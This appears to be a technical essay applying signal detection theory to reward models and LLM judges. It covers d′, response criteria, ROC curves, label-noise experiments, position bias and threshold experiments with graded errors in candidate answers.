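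The √2 rule also requires the evidence from the two answers to be independent. The reward model in the previous section was right on 57% of pairs from unrelated requests but 80% of pairs in which the flawed notice was an edited copy. One omission lowered its score by 0.8 on average, and the scores had a standard deviation of 3, so d′ is only 0.27 for single notices. The √2 rule correctly predicts 57% from this value, but applying the pairwise formula to the 80% for edited copies gives d′ = 1.19. A reward model can therefore be good at comparing two versions of a text but almost useless for deciding, with a fixed cutoff, whether a single text is acceptable.

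### ROC curves and unequal variances

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots H against F for every possible cutoff. The strict and lenient judges lie at different points on the same curve, while the neutral judge's curve lies below theirs. The experimenter can score each answer once with a reward model and then try every cutoff. An LLM judge that gives only a verdict provides a single point on the curve. If it rates its confidence on a five-level scale, the four boundaries between ratings provide four points.

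The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed answer produces more evidence of an error than a randomly chosen sound one. Whatever the shape of the distributions, it therefore equals the accuracy of an unbiased forced choice between independently drawn answers. It is 0.86 for both the strict and lenient judges.

Plotting z(H) against z(F) tests whether the two distributions have the same spread. If they do, the points fall on a line with a slope of 1. For normal distributions with unequal spreads, the slope s is the standard deviation for sound answers divided by the standard deviation for flawed ones. Flawed answers may well vary more, because the same number of omissions can be glaring in one notice and harmless in another.

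Suppose the evidence for sound answers has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence for flawed answers has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With the cutoff at 0.5, H is 0.84, F is 0.31 and the usual formula gives d′ = 1.5. Moving the cutoff to 2 lowers H to 0.50 and F to 0.02 but raises d′ to 2.0. A prompt change that only made the judge more reluctant to report errors would therefore look like better discrimination.

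The measure d_a avoids this by dividing the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s·z(F)].

In the example, s is 0.67 and d_a is 1.57 at either cutoff. Calculating d_a requires s, so the experimenter needs at least two points on the curve. This matters for experiments that try to shift a criterion. One such experiment is *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), which treats three language models as observers and includes unequal-variance models.

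d′ also assumes normal distributions. *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* (Kornbrot, 2005) describes a logistic alternative based on Luce's choice theory, which replaces d′ with half the difference between the log-odds of H and F. This gives 1.30 for the strict and lenient judges and 1.10 for the neutral one, so their ranking stays the same. Kornbrot also reanalysed data from four people who judged line lengths and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. Estimates of d′ from each person's ordinary cutoff closely matched those from the full curve, but estimates at the extreme confidence ratings were often lower. This limited evidence suggests that one pair of rates can be enough if the judge's cutoff is moderate.

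### Judges near ceiling

If a judge catches every flaw, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. Landy describes two standard corrections. One adds half a trial to both outcomes in a row, but only if that row has a perfect score, so 20 correct rejections and 0 false alarms become 20.5 and 0.5. The other, which Hautus proposed in 1995 as less biased, always adds half a trial to all four outcomes.

Both corrections keep d′ finite but don't make it informative, because the value for a judge that makes no mistakes depends only on the number of trials. With the Hautus correction, d′ is 4.67 if the judge makes no mistakes on 50 sound and 50 flawed answers, and 6.18 if it makes none on 500 of each. The criterion is just as unstable. In the smaller test, one miss and no false alarms give c = +0.22, while one false alarm and no misses give −0.22, so a single error determines whether the judge looks lenient or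 strict.

Estimates of d′ are less precise near ceiling even when no score is perfect, because the normal curve is flat there and a small change in a rate causes a large change in z. With 50 answers of each kind, the standard error of d′ is about 0.27 when H is 0.75 and F is 0.25, but about 0.58 when H is 0.98 and F is 0.02. Testing subtler errors usually helps more than adding easy ones.

### Does the criterion measure only response bias?

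A change in what a judge perceives can appear in c rather than d′, so c does not measure only how the judge chooses to respond. Witt and colleagues show this with a simulation of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which outward-pointing tails make a line look longer and inward-pointing tails make it look shorter. Their simulated observers saw lines of 5 cm or 7 cm and answered "long" if the perceived length exceeded 6 cm. The tails changed the perceived length but not this rule, yet the illusion changed c and left d′ unaffected.

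Perceived lengths in the simulation have a standard deviation of 1.2 cm. Without tails, d′ is 1.67 and c is 0. If outward tails add 0.8 cm to both lines, H rises from 80% to 93% and F from 20% to 43%, so d′ stays at 1.67 but c falls to −0.67. Lowering the observer's cutoff by 0.8 cm instead would produce the same rates.

A preference for long answers could affect an LLM judge in the same way. If length makes both sound and flawed answers seem better, the judge reports fewer errors in long answers. Its c rises while d′ stays the same, just as if it applied a more lenient standard to them. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* explains that behaviour shows only where the criterion lies relative to the internal responses, and that finding its absolute position would require measuring the internal state directly. A reward model's score provides such a measure,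 so if long answers score higher and the cutoff is fixed, the evidence must have shifted rather than the criterion.

The source of a bias matters when answer lengths vary within a test. In the line example, d′ is 1.67 for each kind of tail separately. If the experimenter pools equal numbers of lines with inward and outward tails, H is 75%, F is 25% and d′ falls to 1.35, because the illusion adds item noise. Similarly, a preference for longer answers can leave d′ unchanged among long answers and among short ones but lower it on a benchmark that mixes them, so a low d′ doesn't prove that the judge fails to detect errors.

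Witt and colleagues identify one case in which the ambiguity disappears. If a manipulation shifts the evidence only when a signal is present, and the other trials truly contain no signal, the perceptual effect appears in d′. With the midpoint formula, c also changes, by half as much as d′, so the false-alarm rate is the safer guide to whether the cutoff moved. This condition is hard to meet for learned judges because even a complete notice, which contains no omission, has a length and style that can affect the evidence.

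#### Experiments that separate the two biases

People can deliberately imitate a perceptual bias. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* (Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon, 2013) describes an experiment in which observers judged whether the middle of three blobs was above or below the line through the outer two. When they followed the rule "respond up when unsure", their psychometric functions moved sideways without becoming measurably less steep.

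Morgan and colleagues recommend designs in which no simple guessing rule can produce a consistent bias. To test whether a tilted frame changes what looks vertical, they showed two pairs of dots, one after the other, and asked which pair was closer to vertical. They also varied a baseline tilt (a "roving pedestal") among −2, 0 and 2 degrees. With this design, an observer could not fake the illusion by guessing "opposite to the frame" when unsure.

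Another approach reverses the meaning of the responses. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, asked people whether a striped pattern pointed up or down relative to a reference point imagined on its left or right. Switching sides reversed which key meant clockwise, so someone who saw the pattern as rotated would change keys, while someone who preferred the "up" key would keep pressing it. Of the 32 participants, 30 had a sensory bias and 15 had a decisional one.

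A participant might also follow a subtler rule, such as "when unsure, choose whatever means clockwise", which would look like a sensory bias. Linares and colleagues checked for this with another task, which asked whether the pattern was aligned with the reference, so that neither response meant clockwise. The sensory biases from the two tasks were strongly correlated (r = 0.81), which such a rule would not explain.

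*The length of a piece of string* applies the reversal to line lengths, asking which line is larger in one condition and which is smaller in the other. The equivalent questions for learned judges are "Which answer is better?" and "Which answer is worse?" Suppose a judge compares pairs of equally good notices. It names the first as better in 70% of trials and names the first as worse in 45% when asked the opposite question. The judge therefore favors the first notice in 70% of trials under one wording and 55% under the other. These rates correspond to z values of 0.52 and 0.13. Their average, 0.33, estimates how much better the first notice seems because of its position. Half their difference, 0.20, estimates the preference for answering "first".

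The same pair of questions would separate a preference for longer answers from a habit of naming the longer answer when unsure. The calculation assumes that the judge discriminates equally well under both wordings, which is not guaranteed even for people. In 6 of the 34 data sets from their main experiment, Linares and colleagues needed different amounts of noise for the two reference positions.

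Dong and colleagues used reversed questions to study language models' decisions about whether to act. They asked either whether using a tool was wise or whether it was a mistake, so that "no" meant act in the reversed wording. Most models seemed reluctant to act under the original wording. For 4 of the 16 models tested with reversed wordings, a preference for the word "no" explained nearly all of this reluctance. The other 12 remained reluctant after correcting for that preference. A yes/no judge could have a similar preference, and an experimenter who asks only "Is there an error?" would mistake it for leniency.

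### Youden's J and balanced accuracy

Developers often use a pointwise judge to compare how often models make errors. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing the judge with the highest Youden's J, which is H − F. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order. If two models' true error rates differ by Δ, the judge's reported rates differ by J·Δ on average. With J = 0.5, a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 5.

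The strict, lenient and neutral judges all have J = 0.5, so they would preserve differences between models equally well. But two of them could do better with another cutoff, which J does not show. Collot and colleagues give two real examples of choosing between judges, each with a labelled test set of 1,000 answers. The last column of the table adds d′, calculated from their counts with the Hautus correction.

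| Example | H | F | Accuracy | J | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, judge A | 0.76 | 0.15 | 85% | 0.61 | 1.8 |
| Safety violations, judge B | 0.57 | 0.08 | 90% | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| Second example, judge A | 0.25 | 0.025 | 83% | 0.225 | 1.3 |
| Second example, judge B | 0.20 | 0 | 84% | 0.20 | 2.4 |

In the safety example, judge B has the higher ordinary accuracy because only 8.3% of the answers contain violations, but judge A has the higher J and d′. In the second example, judge A has a slightly higher J, but judge B has a much higher d′. Judge B raised no false alarms on 800 negative answers but missed 80% of the positives. If the equal-variance model holds, a lower cutoff could raise judge B's J to about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for judge A. This estimate depends heavily on the zero false alarms, so a developer should test the lower cutoff before relying on it. If neither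 judge's cutoff can change, J is the better measure for choosing between them.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges with random error rates, though they did not test d′. Balanced accuracy identified the judge that best ranked five models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy and 61.7% for F1, a common measure that ignores correct rejections.

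### Correcting pass rates

A developer who knows H and F can also correct the pass rate that a judge reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Lee and colleagues follow medical usage and call the rate of correctly passing good answers "sensitivity", which is a different quantity from d′. If "yes" again means reporting an error, their formula becomes

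true pass rate = (p + H − 1)/(H − F),

where p is the proportion of answers that the judge passes. The denominator is J.

In their main example, the judge rejects 70% of incorrect answers and 10% of correct ones. If it passes 60% of a model's answers, the corrected pass rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 50%. With this judge, the raw pass rate is too high when the true pass rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

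The correction adds uncertainty because H and F must be estimated from answers that people have labelled. With 100 labelled correct answers, 100 labelled incorrect ones, and an unlimited number that only the judge has assessed, the 95% interval around the corrected 50% runs from about 41% to 59%. If people instead labelled a random sample of 200 of the model's answers, the interval would be narrower, from 43% to 57%, without using the judge. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when using a judge is more efficient than using human labels alone. At a pass rate of 50%, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers must be right about 85% of the time to meet it, which corresponds to d′ ≈ 2.1. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena met the general version of the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

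The correction still reduced bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the labelled pairs set aside to estimate its error rates, the corrected win rates of all six models were closer to the human figures than the raw win rates were. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of repetitions, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled answers as on the new ones, and they warn that differences in length, style or prompt type could violate this assumption. Differences in error magnitude could also violate it, since H depends on error magnitude. Suppose the judge rejects 70% of the flawed answers in the labelled set but only 50% in the new set, where the errors are subtler. If half of the new answers are correct, the judge will pass 70% of the new answers, and the formula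 will estimate that 67% are correct instead of 50%. A developer can avoid this mistake by estimating H separately at several error magnitudes, but still has to know which magnitudes are common in the new answers.

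## Do reward-model margins grow with the size of the error?

Reward models give larger margins, on average, to pairs that people clearly tell apart than to pairs that people call ties. How the margin grows between those extremes is unknown. No published experiment appears to have inserted errors of graded size into answers and then either fitted a psychometric function to a scalar reward model's choices or plotted its mean margin at each error size. The closest studies vary the position or type of the error, the quality of the training labels, or the strength of human preference.

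### Errors inserted into long answers

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, came closest to a threshold experiment with their "needle-in-a-haystack" test. They had Gemini 2.5 write answers to 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of an answer and, so that both copies contained an interruption, a similar but correct or harmless passage at the same place in the other.

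This matching is important because harmless additions also change a reward model's score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a small example with the question "What is the capital of Italy?" The reward model scored "Rome" highest and gave lower scores to both "Rome, GA", which is wrong, and "It is Rome", which is correct. The paper attributes the lower score for "It is Rome" to a preference for direct answers. Without a matched control, the margin between "Rome" and "Rome, GA" would combine the effect of the error with the effect of the extra words.

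Huang and colleagues tested one reward model, Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and one LLM judge, GPT-4o. The reward model's accuracy changed little with answer length but was higher when the error came near the end. GPT-4o was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and less accurate on longer ones, especially when the error was in the middle. Error position therefore adds item noise, so a threshold experiment should spread errors evenly over positions or keep the position fixed.

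Huang and colleagues' test has no clear scale of error magnitude. It used one insertion per 1,000 tokens to keep the density constant. If an 8,000-token answer contains eight errors, the number of errors rises with length, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But the total of 7,200 pairs equals 100 instructions × 36 insertions (1 + 2 + … + 8) × 2 kinds of error, which suggests that each pair differs in only one insertion. The reward model's steady accuracy could therefore mean either that seven more errors didn't make the flawed answer easier to identify or that 7,000 more tokens didn't make a single error harder to detect. Huang and colleagues report accuracy but not margins, which might have changed even where accuracy didn't.

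Inserted errors may also be unusually easy to detect. When Malik and colleagues built the factuality questions for RewardBench 2, they collected some wrong answers that language models produced naturally and others that models wrote when told to make subtle factual errors. Reward models scored lowest on questions whose wrong answers were all natural. A threshold measured with inserted errors could therefore be too low for the mistakes that occur in practice.

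### Errors that contradict and errors that omit

The type of error can matter as much as its size. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs to reward models that score solutions to maths problems. They removed the question, replaced its numbers with random ones, or paired the solution with a different question. They also cut the first or last half of the solution, or left only the final answer.

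Removing the question changed the scores least. Random numbers in the question changed them much more, particularly on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, and leaving only the final answer also had a large effect. But Xu and colleagues measured the absolute change, |r − r*|, where r is the original score and r* is the score after the alteration. A large value could mean that the score rose, so these results are not margins.

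Their best-of-N results do point in one direction. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks when the reward model selects one of several solutions. In the first column of results, a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model chooses among 16 solutions from a Qwen model. In the second, an 8-billion-parameter reward model chooses among 8 solutions from a weaker Llama model.

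| Input to the reward model | Qwen solutions | Llama solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No selection by reward | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of solution removed | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Last half of solution removed | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| Wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

The differences for Qwen are small because selection adds only 2.1 points. For Llama, selection adds 10.4 points; a wrong question eliminates this gain, while removing the question reduces it by 3.0 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models' scores depend more on whether a solution is consistent than on whether it answers the question. Their evidence is suggestive, but a maths solution often restates the relevant parts of the question, so a model could score it sensibly without seeing the question.

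If the conclusion holds for other tasks, contradictions should produce larger margins than omissions. A notice that gives two different moving dates contradicts itself, whereas a notice without parking arrangements is flawed only because the user asked for them. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found a similar contrast in a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The model recognised circular reasoning with 91% accuracy but missing reasoning steps with only 49%, in solutions that still reached the correct answer. The paper does not match the two kinds of error for severity, so differences in severity could explain part of the gap. Even so, pooling the two kinds in one experiment would produce a curve that describes neither.

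### Designs that fix the shape in advance

The training target for process reward models ignores error size. According to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), the model estimates the probability that a solution contains an error up to a given step. The label is 0 until the first error and 1 from then on. A sign error and an absurd inference get the same label, and later errors don't change it. An ideal model's score would therefore change only at the first error.

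Real models only partly follow this pattern. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) plots scores for two example solutions. Its own model's score drops at the first error and stays low, while another process reward model sometimes gives high scores after a fatal error. Two examples are too few to show how common either behaviour is.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, provide a larger test at a single error magnitude. They had a language model insert one plausible mistake, such as a sign flip, midway through half of their reasoning chains. Across 4,687 chains, scores from the process reward model Math-Shepherd-7B correlated at 0.381 with correctness. If about half the chains were correct and the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, this corresponds to d′ ≈ 0.82, or 72% accuracy in a forced choice between a correct chain and an unrelated incorrect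 one. That would be one point on an accuracy curve, and finding the slope would require testing smaller and larger mistakes.

Other developers build severity into the reward. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-ERM*, trained a model to compare an image of a chart or table with an attempted reproduction and list every discrepancy with its severity. They add up the severities, divide by the largest total in the batch, and subtract the result from 1. In a batch of three attempts with totals of 1, 2 and 4, the rewards are 0.75, 0.5 and 0. This formula makes the reward fall linearly with the total severity that the model reports, at a rate that depends on the worst attempt in the batch. The linear relationship therefore doesn't show whether the model notices small errors.

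Liu and colleagues also give examples of similarity scores that barely drop despite visible errors. A table with a wrong header structure and wrong numbers still scored 0.92 on a text-based measure. A chart with errors in its colour bar, bubble positions and vertical axis scored above 0.99 on a measure based on image features. These are simple similarity measures, not models trained on human preferences, but they illustrate how a continuous score can barely change when there are errors that matter to a user.

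### What happens to the margin when training labels are wrong

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an S-shaped margin curve that is easy to mistake for a psychometric function. The experiment was motivated by a test in which 50 people chose between two chatbot answers and then justified their choice. On 4 of 20 trials, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed only 9% of these swaps, so Wu asked how much unreliable labels would damage a reward model.

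Wu used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of its 160,800 training pairs. The reward models were DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters), trained five times at each level, and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), trained three times. Wu tested them all on the same 8,552 unaltered pairs and fitted the mean margin with

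m(s) = m₀/(1 + e^(k(s − s₅₀))),

where s is the share of swapped labels, m₀ is the mean margin without swaps, k is the steepness, and s₅₀ is the share at which the margin falls to half of m₀. The margin halved at 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy hardly changed at first, and stayed above 61% until 30% of the labels were wrong.

Bradley–Terry theory explains why swapping labels reduces accuracy less than it reduces the margin. If a fraction p of people prefer the better answer and a share s of the labels are swapped, the fraction of labels favoring that answer becomes p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. The next table applies this formula to a pair where 90% of people prefer the better answer, and also shows how much accuracy Wu's DeBERTa models lost.

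| Labels swapped | Ideal margin at 90% agreement | DeBERTa's loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | – |
| 10% | 1.52 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 1.05 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.66 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

The ideal margin shrinks steadily as more labels are wrong but stays positive until half of them are, so an ideal model would keep choosing the better answer. Accuracy stays the same if the scatter of the margins shrinks in proportion to their mean. In this calculation, the margin must halve by the time 25% of the labels are wrong, whatever the level of agreement. Gemma's margin did not halve until 32.6%, perhaps because Wu trained for only one pass through the data, which may have left the model's margins below their ideal values even with clean labels.

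With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa reversed its preference on 11% of test pairs, but its accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. Wu also used the damaged models to select the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the undamaged model scored the selected answers no higher than randomly chosen ones, yet the damaged model's own scores for its selections still rose as it had more answers to choose from.

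Wu calls s₅₀ the ED₅₀, a pharmacological term for the dose that produces half the maximum effect. The dose here is damage to the training labels. The test answers never change, so the curve doesn't measure how large an error must be for a reward model to detect it, and 16.3% is not a discrimination threshold. With only five levels and none between 30% and 50%, the data are also weak evidence that the decline is S-shaped. The experiment does show that a small margin need not mean poor discrimination.

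### Margins and the strength of human preference

If margins track how much better one answer is, they should be larger when people agree strongly. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared pairs where annotators agreed on the better answer with pairs that most annotators called ties. On the MultiPref dataset, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward had a mean margin of 7.33 for agreed preferences and 3.48 for ties. A Bradley–Terry model that they trained on majority labels gave average probabilities of 0.79 for agreed preferences and 0.66 for ties, which correspond to margins of about 1.3 and 0.7.

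The margins for ties are partly an artefact because Zhang and colleagues always subtracted the lower score from the higher one, so any scatter in the scores produces a positive margin even if the true mean difference is zero. They also found that margins on pairs where annotators disagreed were similar to those on pairs where they agreed, even in models trained on every individual label. In theory, margins should be near zero when opinion is evenly split. These reward models instead gave sizeable margins for differences in style or length that some people liked and others disliked, so a large margin is poor evidence of a large error.

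*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged their margins for each pair of answers. The larger the average margin, the more often the human label agreed with GPT-4's. The margin is therefore evidence of how reliable a label is, but the paper didn't measure how much the answers differed, so this result doesn't show which errors produce large margins.

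The scale of the margin also depends on training choices. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 3 or 10, with larger weights for pairs whose answers differ more in quality. Larger margins for larger gaps may therefore partly reflect the weights that the developer chose.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) changed the loss function and reduced wrong verdicts on RewardBench from 433 to 282. The mean size of the margin on wrong verdicts fell much further, from 3.827 to 0.501. The paper interprets this as a large reduction in the severity of errors, but the new loss may simply have put all the scores on a smaller scale. Dividing each model's margins by their standard deviation would help separate these explanations.

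Ordinary preference labels make the problem harder because they record only which answer someone prefers. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, added information about preference strength, such as how quickly a person answered. In simulations, where the true quality gaps were known, their method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. They measured success by the correlation between the sizes of the true and predicted gaps.

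That correlation would be a poor guide to the shape of a margin curve. For one to five omissions, the mean margin correlates with the number of omissions at 0.99 on the compressive curve described earlier and still at 0.87 on the saturating curve. A high correlation would show that margins increase with error magnitude, but they could still have almost stopped increasing at four or five omissions.

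*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) collected people's reports of preference strength, expressed as amounts they would be willing to pay, and found that these amounts cluster more tightly and have thinner tails than a logistic distribution. The paper presents this as evidence against Bradley–Terry. But the formula's logistic curve describes variation in judgements of a single pair, while the distribution of reported strengths also depends on which pairs the researchers selected. The mismatch therefore doesn't show how margins should grow with the size of the error.

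### Score differences in machine translation

Machine-translation researchers have already worked out how large a score difference must be before people are likely to agree with it. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) used human assessments of 6,530 pairs of translation systems. For each size of difference in an automatic metric's scores, they calculated how often the human assessors preferred the system with the better score.

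The table gives some of the differences they estimated. BLEU counts word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, while COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 are neural networks trained to predict quality.

| Agreement with people | BLEU | COMET-22 | CometKiwi-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.79 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 90% | Never reached | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The same score difference means different things on different metrics, just as the same margin does on different reward models. A developer could build this kind of table for reward models by comparing margins with human choices.

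Kocmi and colleagues obtained these values by fitting the curve f(x) = φ₁/(1 + e^(−φ₂x)), where x is the score difference and φ₁ is the ceiling. They describe the choice of a sigmoid as arbitrary. When the scores are equal, this curve is at half its ceiling. The BLEU values imply a ceiling of about 88%, so the curve starts at 44%, below the 50% that guessing would give. A psychometric function with a fixed guess rate avoids this problem. The fitted curve can also differ considerably from the data. It reaches 80% at 2.34 BLEU points, but the unsmoothed results reach 80% at about 3.5.

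The relationship also depends on whether the systems are related. A gain of 2 BLEU points matched human judgments about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. This resembles the theoretical difference between comparing edited copies and comparing independently written answers. Each score in this study is an average over many sentences, which removes much of the item noise, so thresholds for single answers would have to be larger.

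These results form a preference curve, with human agreement in place of the theoretical probability. A margin curve would require errors of known size. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) provides part of the necessary design. It compares each translation's score with that of a minimally altered copy, and it includes acceptable variations as well as errors, so it can check whether a metric penalises all changes, even acceptable ones. However, it sorts the alterations by type rather than size. It also standardises the score differences within each metric. An experimenter who wants a threshold should divide by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean, because the verdict changes where the original difference is zero, and subtracting the mean would move that point.

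### Which margin shapes are still possible

For ordinary reward models, the curve relating margin to error size could be linear, compressive, saturating or accelerating. The evidence can't distinguish these shapes because it compares only two levels, agreed preferences and ties, and any rising curve can pass through two points. The curve might even fall in places, if the larger error is an omission that barely changes the score and the smaller one is a contradiction that lowers it sharply. Saturation is most plausible for process reward models, whose training target stops changing after the first error, but nobody appears to have measured how their scores respond to a second or third.

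A fairly small experiment could rule out some of these shapes. At five omissions, the linear, compressive and saturating curves in the earlier example predict mean margins of 4.00, 1.79 and 1.20. With 100 different notices and a standard deviation of 1, each mean would have a standard error of 0.1, small enough to tell the curves apart. Accuracy would separate the compressive and saturating curves less clearly, since they predict 96% and 88% correct choices.

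## How does an LLM judge's accuracy change with the quality gap?

LLM judges usually return a verdict without a margin, so experimenters have to measure their accuracy directly at each quality gap. The requirement ladder of Usami and colleagues comes closest to a psychometric experiment. Accuracy rose with the gap for the weakest of their three judges, but the other two were already close to perfect at the smallest gap. Most other studies lack a controlled scale of errors and instead measure how often a judge changes its verdict when the two answers swap places, which is related to accuracy but different from it.

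### The requirement ladder

For each of the ten tasks, Usami and colleagues wrote six answers that meet zero to five of the five requirements, adding one requirement at a time in a fixed order. They matched the answers in length so that a judge could not use length to pick the better one. The six answers form 15 pairs per task, and showing each pair in both orders gives 300 trials across the ten tasks. The answers differ by one requirement in 100 trials and by five in only 20. The researchers counted ties as misses.

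The judges were Llama-3.1-8B (Llama-8B), Qwen2.5-14B (Qwen-14B) and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (Qwen-32B). The table shows each judge's accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals, and the smallest quality gap at which it reached 75%.

| Judge | Gap of one | Gap of five | 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 61% (51–70%) | 100% (84–100%) | 4 |
| Qwen-14B | 100% (96–100%) | 100% (84–100%) | 1 or less |
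| Qwen-32B | 94% (88–97%) | 100% (84–100%) | 1 or less |

These intervals treat every trial as independent, but the 100 trials at a gap of one come from 50 pairs and only ten tasks. If a judge's mistakes cluster in certain tasks, the real uncertainty is larger. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and its October 2026 revision analyses the results by task instead.

The experiment also included 120 trials in which the judge compared two empty strings, two blank answers or two identical texts, so there was nothing to distinguish. Usami and colleagues call a preference in such a trial "dark current", after the signal that a light detector produces in darkness. Llama-8B preferred one of the two in 67% of these trials, while the Qwen models always declared a tie. The 67% combines the different kinds of input, which the October version separates. The separation matters because a judge that behaves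 oddly on two empty strings might still handle identical answers correctly.

### Why the ladder can't locate most thresholds

The ladder starts near the top of Qwen-32B's curve. When two answers met the same requirements, the judge picked a winner in 26% of trials, so it would pick any particular answer in about 13%. Suppose its accuracy follows a Weibull curve that rises from 13% towards 100% and passes through 94% at one missing requirement. The curve then reaches 75% at a gap of 0.47 requirements if β is 1, or 0.83 if β is 4. Both curves exceed 99% at gaps of two or more, so the rest of the ladder can't distinguish them. Qwen-14B's results provide even less information because it made no mistakes at a gap of one.

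Only Llama-8B has a threshold inside the ladder. Its threshold is 4, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 4.0, and the estimate depends mainly on 60 trials at a gap of 3 and 40 at a gap of 4. Usami and colleagues estimated the threshold with isotonic regression, which assumes only that accuracy never falls as the gap grows. This method doesn't require choosing a formula for the curve, but it gives no slope.

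The reported d′ at a gap of five is 3.38 for all three judges. The half-trial correction gives exactly this value for ten perfect trials in each order, so 3.38 reflects only the size of the test.

A gap of one also combines different stimulus strengths, since it includes comparing an answer that meets no requirements with one that meets one, and comparing an answer that meets four with one that meets five. If something like Weber's law applied, the first comparison would be easier. Averaging the two could make the accuracy curve look shallower than the curve for any fixed starting point. A better experiment would keep one answer in each pair complete, as in the office-notice example.

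### Preferences between equally good answers

A judge can pass the test with identical answers just by detecting that the texts match, so Usami and colleagues also wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words. Llama-8B chose one of the two answers in 100% of trials, Qwen-14B in 99% and Qwen-32B in 26%. The next table helps explain why by comparing the verdicts from the two orders. It gives the number of pairs with each outcome, calculated from the published rates.

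| Judge | Same answer in both orders | Same position in both orders | Choice in one order, tie in the other | Tie in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Each pair is judged twice, once in each order, so a false preference in only one order adds half as much to the overall rate as one in both orders. Qwen-32B stated a preference in both orders for 5 of the 60 pairs and in one order for 21, which gives the observed rate of (5 + 21/2)/60, or 26%.

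Llama-8B and Qwen-14B have almost the same rate of false preferences, but for different reasons. Llama-8B nearly always chose by position. Qwen-14B chose the same answer in both orders for 27 pairs, which suggests that it preferred certain wordings. However, a judge that chose at random on every trial would also choose the same answer in about half the pairs and the same position in the other half. Only repeated trials in the same order could show whether Qwen-14B's preferences are stable.

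One-sided verdicts can arise when a small preference combines with a position bias. Suppose a judge declares a tie unless its evidence exceeds 0.5 in either direction. Its preference for one answer's wording contributes 0.4, and its bias toward whichever answer comes first contributes 0.3, so neither is enough for a verdict alone. When the preferred answer comes first, the two add up to 0.7 and it wins. When it comes second, the bias favors the other answer, leaving 0.1, and the judge declares a tie.

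A consistent preference between these answers counts as an error here only because the task defines quality as the number of requirements met. Usami and colleagues acknowledge that people may also see a difference in style or clarity.

### Did the strict prompt change the criterion or the resolution?

Usami and colleagues then gave Qwen-32B a stricter prompt that told it to declare a tie whenever two answers differed only in wording, style, fluency or length. This eliminated the false preferences, but also almost half of the correct choices at a quality gap of one.

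| Trials | Original prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good answers: chose one | 25.8% | 0% |
| Gap of one: correct | 94% | 50% |
| Gap of one: tie | 6% | 50% |
| Gap of one: wrong | 0% | 0% |
| Gap of five: correct | 100% | 100% |

The June version concluded that the prompt had changed the judge's criterion for declaring a tie but not the judge's resolution (its ability to discriminate). The October version withdraws this conclusion because the data can't establish it.

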